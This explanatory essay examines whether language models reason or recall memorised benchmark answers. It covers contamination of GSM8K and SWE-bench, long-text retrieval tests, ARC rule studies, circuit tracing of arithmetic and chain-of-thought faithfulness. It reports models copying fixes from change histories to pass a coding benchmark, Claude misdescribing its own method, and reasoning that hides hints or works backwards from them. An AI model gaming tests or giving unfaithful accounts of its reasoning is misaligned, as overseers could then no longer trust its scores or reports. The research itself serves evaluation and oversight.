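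Harder problems could also lower scores, so the researchers matched the new problems to the old GSM8K ones in number of steps and size of answers, then checked the match. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two language models released before GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

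The models with the largest drops scored 8% lower on the new problems than on the old ones. Nearly every Phi and Mistral model dropped to some degree, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. Models that assigned the old questions a higher probability, a possible sign that they had been trained on the wording, also tended to drop more, although the relationship was loose.

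The missing drop among the leading models doesn't show that they hadn't memorised the test. Suppose a model reasons correctly on a share r of the questions and remembers the answers to a share m of the old ones, independently, as in the earlier example of the model that scored 80 out of 100. Its score on old questions is 1 − (1 − r)(1 − m) and its score on new ones is r, so the difference is

gap = m × (1 − r)

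If the model remembers 60% of the old answers, the gap is 30 points when r is 0.5 but only 3 points when r is 0.95. A strong model could memorise most of the test and gain almost nothing from it. Zhang and colleagues lean towards this explanation. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and they think Mistral is unlikely to have kept the test out of only that model's training text.

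Nor were the weaker models merely reciting. Phi-2 did 6% worse on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

### New names and numbers

Writing a fresh test by hand takes a lot of work. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. For example, a question about the price of a phone call keeps the same solution steps but gets a new price per minute. They also made versions that include an irrelevant remark. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of their 25 models.

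| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Most models did better on the original questions, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation.

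Mirzadeh and colleagues' results are weaker evidence of memorisation than GSM1k. A score of 96 on 100 questions can easily be off by two or three points through luck, so o1-preview's fall of 3.3 points may be due to chance. Other researchers made this objection formally, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that the drops are not statistically significant on their critics' assumptions. Most of the models' scores fell, but this adds little evidence because they all took the same 100 questions and the new versions have slightly larger numbers.

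*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) counts logical errors separately from arithmetic errors. When the numbers in the problems were changed, logical errors rose by 6% for Gemma 2 2B and about 1% for GPT-4o, and fell by 2% for two other small models. If contamination is the cause, it varies a lot from model to model.

The drops in the last column of the table are far too large to be luck. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the models had seen many similar problems in which such a remark required subtraction. If so, the models had memorised a type of solution, which a test for memorised answers would miss.

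Some of these questions are arguably unfair. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a careful person might wonder whether to leave out the donated ones. There are no human scores to settle the matter. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) found a similar weakness using Chinese versions of familiar elementary problems with one condition subtly changed. Some models' performance fell by more than half. Both studies are old by the standards of the field, so they are weak evidence of how often the models of late 2026 make this mistake.

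### Half a question

A more direct way to test for memorisation is to give a model the start of a test question and ask it for the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba that was unusually good at mathematics. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", a related Qwen model continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", which matches a question in the MATH-500 test word for word. It then gave the correct answer, 7.

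The table shows how often two models completed a question word for word after seeing the first 60% of it.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 (a US contest) | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, but only 2% of those from LiveMathBench, which came out after the model. Mathematical skill isn't enough to answer a question without seeing all of it, so this is very strong evidence of memorisation. An old public test isn't necessarily contaminated, though. MinervaMath, in the last row, dates from 2022, and Qwen had memorised hardly any of it.

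The method can miss memorised answers, because a model may know an answer without being able to reproduce the question. The method also can't show that a model relies on memory when it is given the whole question and could work out the answer instead.

Wu and colleagues have some evidence on that second point. Other researchers had found that Qwen's score on MATH-500 improved after training with random rewards, which is puzzling if the training teaches mathematics. Wu and colleagues reproduced this result, then repeated the training on randomly generated calculations of five and ten steps, which can't have been in any training text. Only correct rewards produced a steady improvement on these calculations.

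Their explanation is that random rewards made Qwen retrieve what it had already memorised. The training method stops rewarding a token once its probability has risen by more than 20% in an update. A token that starts at 0.5 reaches this limit at 0.6. For a token that starts at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, which is higher than any probability can be, so the limit never applies. As a result, tokens the model already strongly favours tend to become more probable even when the rewards are random, and memorised answers are full of such tokens. The comparison is not entirely clean, because the calculations were new but also differed from MATH-500 in form and scoring. But anyone who watched only the MATH-500 score during training would have thought the model was learning mathematics.

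### Naming the faulty file

SWE-bench is built from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the project's code and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers reviewed, and for about a year and a half it was the standard measure of AI programming. The bugs, the fixes and the discussions about them are public.

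Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models only a project's name and the text of an issue report, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 did best. The right-hand column leaves out issue reports that mention a file or an import.

| Tasks | o3, all reports | o3, no file mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 63% |
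| Mostly newer reports, same 12 projects | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other popular projects | 55% | 47% |

Somebody who had worked on one of these projects for years could presumably name the right file for many bugs too, so the 76% alone isn't suspicious. The fall to 59% on newer bugs from the same projects is more suspicious, because general familiarity with a project should help with its new bugs as well. However, the newer bugs may also be harder to locate.

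The researchers also deleted the functions that needed fixing and asked the models to rewrite them. For Verified tasks, 34.9% of the five-token sequences Claude 4 Opus wrote also appeared in the real fix, compared with 18.2% for newer tasks from the same projects. Any correct fix will share some text with the real one, so only the difference between the two figures suggests memorisation.

Remembering a fix doesn't always solve the task. *BenchChecker* (2026) describes failures in which a model recalled the right change but put it in the wrong place because it hadn't located the bug. Some answers didn't require memory. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an examination of 251 fixes by an early GPT-4 system, in which about a third of the bug reports already contained the complete solution.

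### Disguising the code

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested newer models by disguising the projects. They reworded the bug report, renamed files and functions throughout, reordered definitions and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. A class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. The bug and the hidden tests stayed the same.

| Model | Original project | Disguised project |
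|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Gemini was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of contamination, which may be why its score fell the most. Renaming accounted for most of the drop, and rewording the report made almost no difference. In one Django task, a model went nearly straight to the faulty file in the original project and finished in 37 actions. In the disguised project, it needed 217 actions to reach the same fix.

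The drop could also reflect the loss of informative names, which help everybody. An engineer who has never seen Django can tell from "QuerySet" that the class has to do with queries, but not from "LedgerSuite". To address this, Chen and colleagues ran a control on 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. If the disguise had reduced its successes by the same fraction as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved about four or five fewer, and chance could hide a difference that small. So familiarity probably explains part of the drop, but this control is too small to show how much.

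### Why OpenAI dropped the test

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that the hidden tests were often wrong. Engineers examined 138 tasks that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the bug report never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

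The second reason was contamination. GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task over 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out whatever they had memorised. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact task text for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both for one Django task, given only the task's ID number.

Together, the two faults make high scores hard to interpret. The audit's flawed tasks make up about 82 of the 500, so a model with no inside knowledge would probably score at most about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's chain of thought mentioned that Django had added such a setting in about version 4.1. Remembering more of the project's history therefore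 helped a model guess what a faulty test required.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation in July. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken too. The top score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and part of that rise may come from tests so lenient that incomplete fixes pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied the fixes from the projects' own change histories rather than working them out or remembering them.

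### Looking things up in a long text

Models also have unusual access to the text in front of them. For each token in a document, a transformer computes a list of numbers called a key. For the token it is working on, it computes another list, called a query. Comparing the query with each key gives a matching score s, and the share of attention that goes to token i is

wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

The network then averages the information stored for all the tokens, using these shares as weights. It repeats this many times with different keys and queries. In this basic formula, a word from 30,000 tokens ago is as easy to reach as the last one, although most models also take position into account.

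The shares have to add up to 1, however, so every extra token reduces the share left for the others. Suppose one token matters and all the others score 0. If the token that matters scores 12, it gets 99% of the attention among 1,000 others and 84% among 32,000. If it scores 8, its share falls from 75% to 9%, so a moderate match gets lost in a long document where a strong one would still get most of the attention.

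The usual test of long-text recall, called needle in a haystack, hides a sentence in a long irrelevant text and asks about it, often using words from that sentence, so a search function could pass. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025) removes the matching words. In an example quoted in *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the hidden sentence is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, a model has to connect the opera house with Dresden.

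All the models accepted at least 128,000 tokens and did well on texts of under 1,000. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of them scored less than half their short-text scores. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Modarressi and colleagues think scores fall because attention has trouble finding the relevant sentence when it shares no words with the question, which fits the arithmetic above. *UNREAL* (2026) reports that adding passages that resemble the question lowers NoLiMa scores more than adding the same number of random passages, as expected if the passages compete.

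Small models still had the problem in late 2026. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) compares NoLiMa with an ordinary question-answering task.

| Model and task | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary questions | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary questions | 85.2% | 75.4% |
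| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 4.0% |

These models seem to read long documents quite well if they are tested only on the ordinary questions. Their scores don't show how much of the problem remains in the leading models of 2026, which are far stronger.

Researchers disagree about why models do worse on long texts. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) attributes the problem to finding the evidence, and adapts NoLiMa so that a model must also cite the sentence it relied on. In one version, the text contains a statement that contradicts general knowledge. For example, if a story placed the Semper Opera House in Lyon, a model that still answered "Dresden" would be relying on its training instead of the document. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that longer inputs make models worse even when they find everything they need. Both explanations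 could be true of different tasks.

People might not do better, since few readers would remember one sentence about Yuki after a whole book. But an overseer can infer less from a model's correct answer than from a person's. Suppose you ask whether a tenant can end a 200-page lease early, and a clause on page 40 allows it with three months' notice. A person who quotes that clause has probably read much of the lease to find it, and would have noticed if page 180 cancelled the right for leases signed after 2020. A model could have found the clause by matching the words "end", "lease" and "early". Even if both answers are correct, only the person's is good evidence that page 180 doesn't cancel the right.

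Testing for understanding therefore requires questions that no single passage can answer. For *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), people who had read a book wrote pairs of nearly identical statements about it, and a model had to tell the true one from the false one. The paper criticises needle tests partly because the planted sentence is unrelated to the surrounding text, which makes it easier to find.

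### Proofs that nobody had written

A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. Even freshly written problems such as those in GSM1k resemble thousands of published ones, so a model might solve them by adapting a solution it remembers. A proof of an open mathematics problem is therefore stronger evidence of reasoning, especially if a computer program has checked that each step follows from earlier ones, which rules out text that only reads like a proof.

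Memory can still play a part in a new proof, which usually builds on published work. A model may recall that work and add only a few steps of its own. Mathematicians also build on what they have read, so this hardly counts against the model, but it makes it hard to measure how much of the argument is new.

An original proof shows that a model can do more than recite. A computer-checked version of a proof that people have already written is weaker evidence of this, because the model can follow the human argument. A model that can prove a new theorem may still recite the answer to a MATH-500 question because that is easier, so even an original proof doesn't show that a particular benchmark score is free of memorised answers.

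### When it matters where the answer came from

People don't think less of a diagnosis because the doctor remembered it from a textbook, and it would be odd to judge models more strictly. If a model fixes a bug in Django partly because it knows Django well, the user still gets a working fix.

Whether memorisation is a problem depends on what someone wants to predict from the score. GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on the original projects and 35.6% on the disguised ones. The first figure is more useful to a team that maintains Django, and the second to a bank with private code that no model has seen, though the bank would do better to test the model on bugs from its own code.

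It also depends on what the model remembers. A doctor who knows why a drug works can tell when it is wrong for an unusual patient, but a model that has stored the answer to one question may repeat it after a detail has changed, as the models did with the kiwis. Its knowledge may also be out of date, and a test made of old questions won't reveal that.

Memorised answers also distort trends in benchmark scores. OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified to track how fast models were improving, as part of its framework for managing dangerous capabilities. By February 2026, it had concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test. A forecast based on those scores would therefore have projected growth in memorisation as well as skill.

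But when the steps of a dangerous task have been published, an auditor shouldn't discount what the model remembers, because recall may be all the task requires.

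## Studies of how models reach correct answers

Rewriting a question can show that a model relied on memory or on a particular cue, but not how it got the answers it still gets right. To find that out, researchers mainly either ask the model to state its rule and judge that rule, or trace the calculation inside the network.

### Judging the stated rule

ARC is a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 to test abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. An early version of OpenAI's o3 scored between 76% and 88%, depending on how much computation it could use. People average 64% on ARC's public evaluation set.

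Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked whether models solve such puzzles with the ideas the designers intended. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles about 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". They gave the puzzles to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. The models saw the grids either as images or as tables of digits from 0 to 9, with one digit for each colour. The human results came from an earlier study, in which online participants saw images and drew their answers with an editing tool.

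The researchers sorted the rules into three kinds. An intended rule uses the designers' concept, an unintended rule fits the demonstrations in some other way, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit them. The sorting takes judgement, and when four members of the team independently sorted the same 192 rules, pairs of them agreed on 84.8% of the rules on average.

Given the puzzles as text, o3 solved 77.1% of them, compared with 73% for people, who saw them as images. The table covers a slightly different setting, in which the models could also run Python programs. Its last four columns break down each solver's correct answers.

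| Solver | Puzzles solved | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People, images | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is uncertain because nearly 19% of people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those were unintended or incorrect, the human figure would be 26%, about the same as o3's, but that is unlikely. Excluding them gives 9%. The difference between o3 and people is probably real, but it could be much smaller than it looks. In the setting without Python, where o3 scored 77.1%, nearly 32% of its correct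 answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule.

### Colour codes treated as numbers

In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input, and a person gave that rule. Claude's rule was to find the values that appear least often and choose the second lowest of them, or the only one if there was just one. This rule also fitted the demonstrations and gave the correct answer. The made-up rows below show how that can happen.

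| Row of colours | Digits | Middle colour | Claude's rule gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, magenta, cyan | 2 6 8 | 6 | 6 |
| green, green, grey, orange, orange | 3 3 5 7 7 | 5 | 5 |
| cyan, red, magenta | 8 2 6 | 2 | 6 |

The two rules agree on the first two rows and disagree on the third. The digits are only labels for colours, so their numerical order means nothing. If the researchers had given magenta the code 9, the first row would read 2 9 8, and Claude's rule would choose cyan.

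People in the earlier study could not have used this rule, because they saw colours, not digits. Beger and colleagues accept that people given the digits might take some of the same shortcuts, which nobody has tested. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the solver from the effect of the format. Their main point still holds, because AI developers had reported high ARC scores using the same digits, and some people had taken those scores as evidence of humanlike abstraction.

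The team also ran a small test that didn't depend on stated rules. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&" and gave the original ARC puzzles to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model newer than o3. Its scores in two runs fell from 77.2% and 80.8% to 63.2% and 67.1%. The model may have used the order of the digits, or it may have seen many ARC puzzles in the usual format during training. Either way, the digits helped, but most of its successes didn't depend on them.

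An unintended rule is not always a shortcut. For a puzzle about extracting an object from a pattern, o3 described a procedure for finding the smallest block that would recreate the pattern if repeated. Few people would describe the rule that way, but it may work on new grids. For a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one whose colour filled the smallest share of its surrounding rectangle. That rule would fail if the bottom shape were dense. Both rules count as unintended, and telling which is a shortcut requires testing them on new grids.

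### Knowing the rule and getting the puzzle wrong

With images, accuracy instead understated how often the models found the intended rule. o3 solved only 29.2% of the puzzles even with Python, but it stated the intended rule for 40.0%. Gemini solved 5.8% and stated the rule for 23.5%, and Claude solved 6.9% and stated it for 14.4%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place.

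When the puzzles were presented as images instead of text, o3's accuracy fell by 46 points, but the share of puzzles for which it stated the intended rule fell by only about 17 points, from 57% to 40%. Much of the lost accuracy therefore seems to come from difficulty reading and drawing the grids. Accuracy alone would understate o3's grasp of the concepts on images (29.2%) and overstate it on text (77.1%).

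### Whether the model used the rule it stated

These findings depend on the model having used the rule it stated. Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid matched the rule that came with it, and for text it did in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the model. When the answer is correct, a match is weak evidence that the model used the rule, because any rule that works on the test grid will match a correct answer, even if the model found the answer some other way and made up the rule afterwards.

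Wrong answers are better evidence of whether a model used the rule it stated. In a puzzle where the top and bottom objects should disappear, Gemini's stated rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by colour code and remove the first two, which led to a wrong grid. When a model makes exactly the mistake its stated rule would produce, it probably used that rule, because the intended method would have given the right answer.

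A model's rule for a given puzzle also varies between attempts. The researchers ran each model three times on 48 puzzles, and all three rules fell into the same category in only 54% to 56% of cases. Each model's overall accuracy and mix of rules hardly changed between runs, so the overall percentages describe a model's general tendencies better than its method on any one puzzle. They also come from 2025 models, which current models far surpass, so they are poor evidence of how often models do this now.

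### Adding by rotation

The other approach is to examine the network's internal computations. Researchers have often studied arithmetic this way because everyone knows the right answers and the usual method. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Clock times work modulo 12, so six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs and failed on the others, but after about 10,000 passes through the training data it got nearly all of the others right too.

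The network had learned to add by rotating around a circle. Take 3 + 4 modulo 5 as a small example. Five positions divide a circle into steps of 72°, so 3 sits at 216° and 4 at 288°. Together they make 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°, the position of 2. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it has to combine them using a rule from school trigonometry. With w as the size of one step, the rule for the cosine is

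cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

and there is a similar one for the sine. The network then scores every possible answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is the right answer.

| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for 3 + 4 modulo 5 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

With 113 positions on a circle, one step is only about 3.2°, so the answers on either side of the right one would score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer's 1. The network separated these answers by using five circles, on which a step was 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as large, and adding up the scores. If the five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total, while an answer one too high or one too low scores about −2.

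Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the network's calculation. Deleting the five circles reduced its accuracy to chance, while deleting the other 95% of possible step sizes slightly improved it. This is strong evidence that the network used trigonometry, which its answers alone would not have revealed, but it comes from one small network that only did addition.

Networks that give the same answers may use different methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which small networks learned qualitatively different ways to do modular addition, depending on their training settings.

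### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic from text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three mid-sized models add two numbers below 100. They found that the models represent a number by its position on a straight line and on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, for example, 17 and 27 sit at the same point because they end in the same digit, and the circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. A line combined with a circle makes a helix.

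To check that the models use this helix, the researchers replaced a model's internal representation of a number during a calculation. For example, while a model works on 20 + 5, they could replace its representation of 20 with the one that the helix formula predicts for 30. If the model uses the helix, its answer should move towards 35. In GPT-J, an older open model, inserting the formula's version had 86% of the effect of inserting GPT-J's own representation of the number. For multiplying by 1.5, the figure was only 66%, so GPT-J probably also uses something else for that task.

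Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the three models add by rotating helices, much as the small network rotated angles. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) had concluded that language models have no single method for arithmetic and instead use many rules of thumb, each in its own neurons. The two accounts may be more similar than they seem, because a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 looks like a rule of thumb on its own but also marks a point on the circle of 10. A complete account would also have to explain the models' mistakes, and GPT-J got nearly a fifth of the sums wrong.

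Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama 3.1 8B, one of the same three models, questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model represents the months as a circle, so the obvious guess is that it moves six places around it. It does something else. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14 by its ordinary method for sums, and then converts 14 to February. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plainer account of the same work by the company where much of the team is based, shows how the addition splits into smaller sums. For 6 + 8, the model works out the remainder on each circle separately:

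| Circle | 6 | 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

The circles of 2, 5 and 10 can't tell 4 from 14, because both numbers leave the same remainders, but larger circles can.

The evidence comes from moving results between questions. When the researchers took the internal result of 6 + 8 and inserted it into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they inserted the result of a month question into a plain sum, the model gave the predicted number, or a number exactly 100 higher, in more than 60% of cases. They traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer, and found that the same neurons handled weekdays and hours.

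This experiment also showed that the model had often added correctly even when its final answer was wrong. Llama often fails when the count runs past December, as in "twenty months after October". For month questions it got wrong, its internal result was still the correct sum in 63% of the insertions. In the October example, it had worked out that 10 + 20 is 30 but hadn't converted 30 to June. A tester who marked only the final answers would have concluded that the model couldn't do the addition.

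Goodfire acknowledges that the account is incomplete. In another experiment, the researchers changed the model's answers by moving the internal sum around its circles, but they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size. Other parts of the network may therefore contribute to the answer.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. Each of a model's neurons usually responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers built a more readable copy of the network from 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept. They then diagrammed how the features influenced one another on the way to the answer.

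To add 36 and 59, Claude used two paths at the same time. One estimated the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, and got about 92. The other found only the last digit, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The trace showed no such steps. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by copying explanations that people write, but learned to add through training that rewarded correct answers however it reached them. On this view, Claude described the wrong method because it had no access to its own, not because it was hiding it.

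Both methods give 95, so the answer alone could not have shown which one the model used. Many mistakes would also look the same. A person who forgets to carry gets 85, and so does a model whose estimate comes out at 88 instead of 92. A better test would use sums with nothing to carry, such as 32 + 54, where an answer of 76 instead of 86 would suggest a bad estimate rather than a slip in carrying.

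Claude gave this account after it had answered in one word, without written working. If it had written out the carrying steps before answering, it might well have used them. The example is therefore good evidence about how a model describes its own mental arithmetic, but weaker evidence about reasoning that it writes out before answering.

Tracing can also reveal abilities that nobody was testing for. The feature that adds 6 and 9 was active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic references. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Claude predicted the year 1995 by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998. Someone reading the reference would probably have assumed that the model remembered or guessed the year.

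Researchers also traced how Claude names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude activated features for Texas and then arrived at Austin. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, it answered "Sacramento", so it was using the intermediate step. They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. A single answer can therefore draw on both reasoning and a memorised association, and there may be no clear way to tell which one produced it.

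These examples are a biased sample because the published cases are the ones that worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. The readable copy also differs from the real network, so they test their conclusions by changing features in the real one. Understanding the results for a prompt of a few dozen words takes several hours of human work, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), so nobody could check the long reasoning of a modern model this way.

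Even a good trace shows only that a mechanism exists and affects the answer to a particular prompt, not how often the model uses it. Failing to find a mechanism is weak evidence that none exists, because so much of the network remains unexplained.

### Cues that a chain of thought leaves out

A chain of thought is much easier to read than a network, but it helps an overseer only to the extent that it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually led to the answer. Anthropic found both faithful and unfaithful chains of thought in the same model, Claude. In a problem that required the square root of 0.64, features for the square root of 64 were active, as the written steps implied. In one that required the cosine of a large number, the written steps described a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it inside the model.

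In a third case, the researchers gave Claude a hint that the final answer was 4. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude worked backwards from the hint. It needed the cosine to be 0.8 to get 4, since 4 divided by 5 is 0.8, so it wrote down 0.8 as if it had calculated it. This is better evidence of unfaithfulness than the missing calculation, because the researchers could see the hint influencing the intermediate step.

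Most studies of faithfulness examine only the model's inputs and outputs. They plant a cue, check whether it changes the answer, and then read the chain of thought to see whether it mentions the cue. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions in which the right option was always in the same position, such as B. The models then often chose that position on the real question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on one set of tasks. Their written reasoning never mentioned the position and instead justified whichever option they had picked.

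Those models are now of historical interest, and they had no special training in reasoning. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, tested two that did. They put a suggested answer in the prompt and measured

disclosure rate = answers changed by the hint in which the reasoning mentions it / all answers changed by the hint

Barez and colleagues report that when a hint changed a model's answer, the chain of thought mentioned the hint about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

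In another study, Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model it was developed from. Training a model to reason therefore seems to help. But the earlier study found a rate of only 39% for R1, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on the kind of hint and on how researchers score a mention. These figures are better treated as results for particular hints than as a general measure of a model's honesty.

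Critics have also warned that tests of this kind can exaggerate the problem. For example, a hint might only decide between two answers the model was already considering, and the rest of its reasoning could still be genuine. A high rate of mentioning hints would not be fully reassuring either, because it would not show that the model used the other steps it wrote down.

### What a faithful explanation requires

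Barez and colleagues set out four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. In their example, a model is asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12. It writes that the third side is 13, adds the three sides and answers 30.

1. Each step must matter. If the model would answer 30 even with the third side changed to 16, that step did no work.
2. The answer must depend on the reasoning. If the prompt contains the false hint that the sides add up to 32, and the model writes out the same steps but answers 32, the hint decided the answer.
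3. The reasoning must be complete, at least about the important causes. A model that used the hint must say so.
4. The reasoning must be sound, meaning that it follows proper standards such as the rules of logic.

The fourth condition, soundness, fits badly with the others, because a model that reasons badly and reports that reasoning accurately is still faithful. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness isn't strictly required, but then list it as a necessary condition. The first three conditions are enough to show how chains of thought go wrong. For example, a model may write that the third side of a triangle is 16, then use the correct value, 13, in the next step without comment. The 13 must have come from somewhere other than the written calculation.

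An obvious test of the first condition is to delete or change a step and see whether the answer changes, but either result can mislead. If you delete "144 = 12 × 12" from a calculation of the square root of 144, a model may still answer 12 because it also remembers the fact, even if the step contributed to its original answer. If the answer does change, it may be because the edited text is unlike anything the model would write.

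Barez and colleagues think the network's structure is part of the cause. A transformer carries out many calculations in parallel, as Claude did when it added 36 and 59, while a chain of thought describes a single sequence of steps, so a short written account will usually leave something out. That seems right, but an account can omit a lot and still be useful, and they accept that a faithful explanation need only cover the causes that matter.

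They also surveyed 1,000 papers on chains of thought, dated from April 2024 to June 2025, and found that 21.7% treated the written reasoning as a true account of how the model worked. The figure was 40% for medicine and 38% for autonomous robots, but those percentages come from only 35 and 37 papers. GPT-4o classified the papers using only extracts from each. Some of the papers that relied on the reasoning may have been right to do so, because it may be faithful on the tasks they studied.

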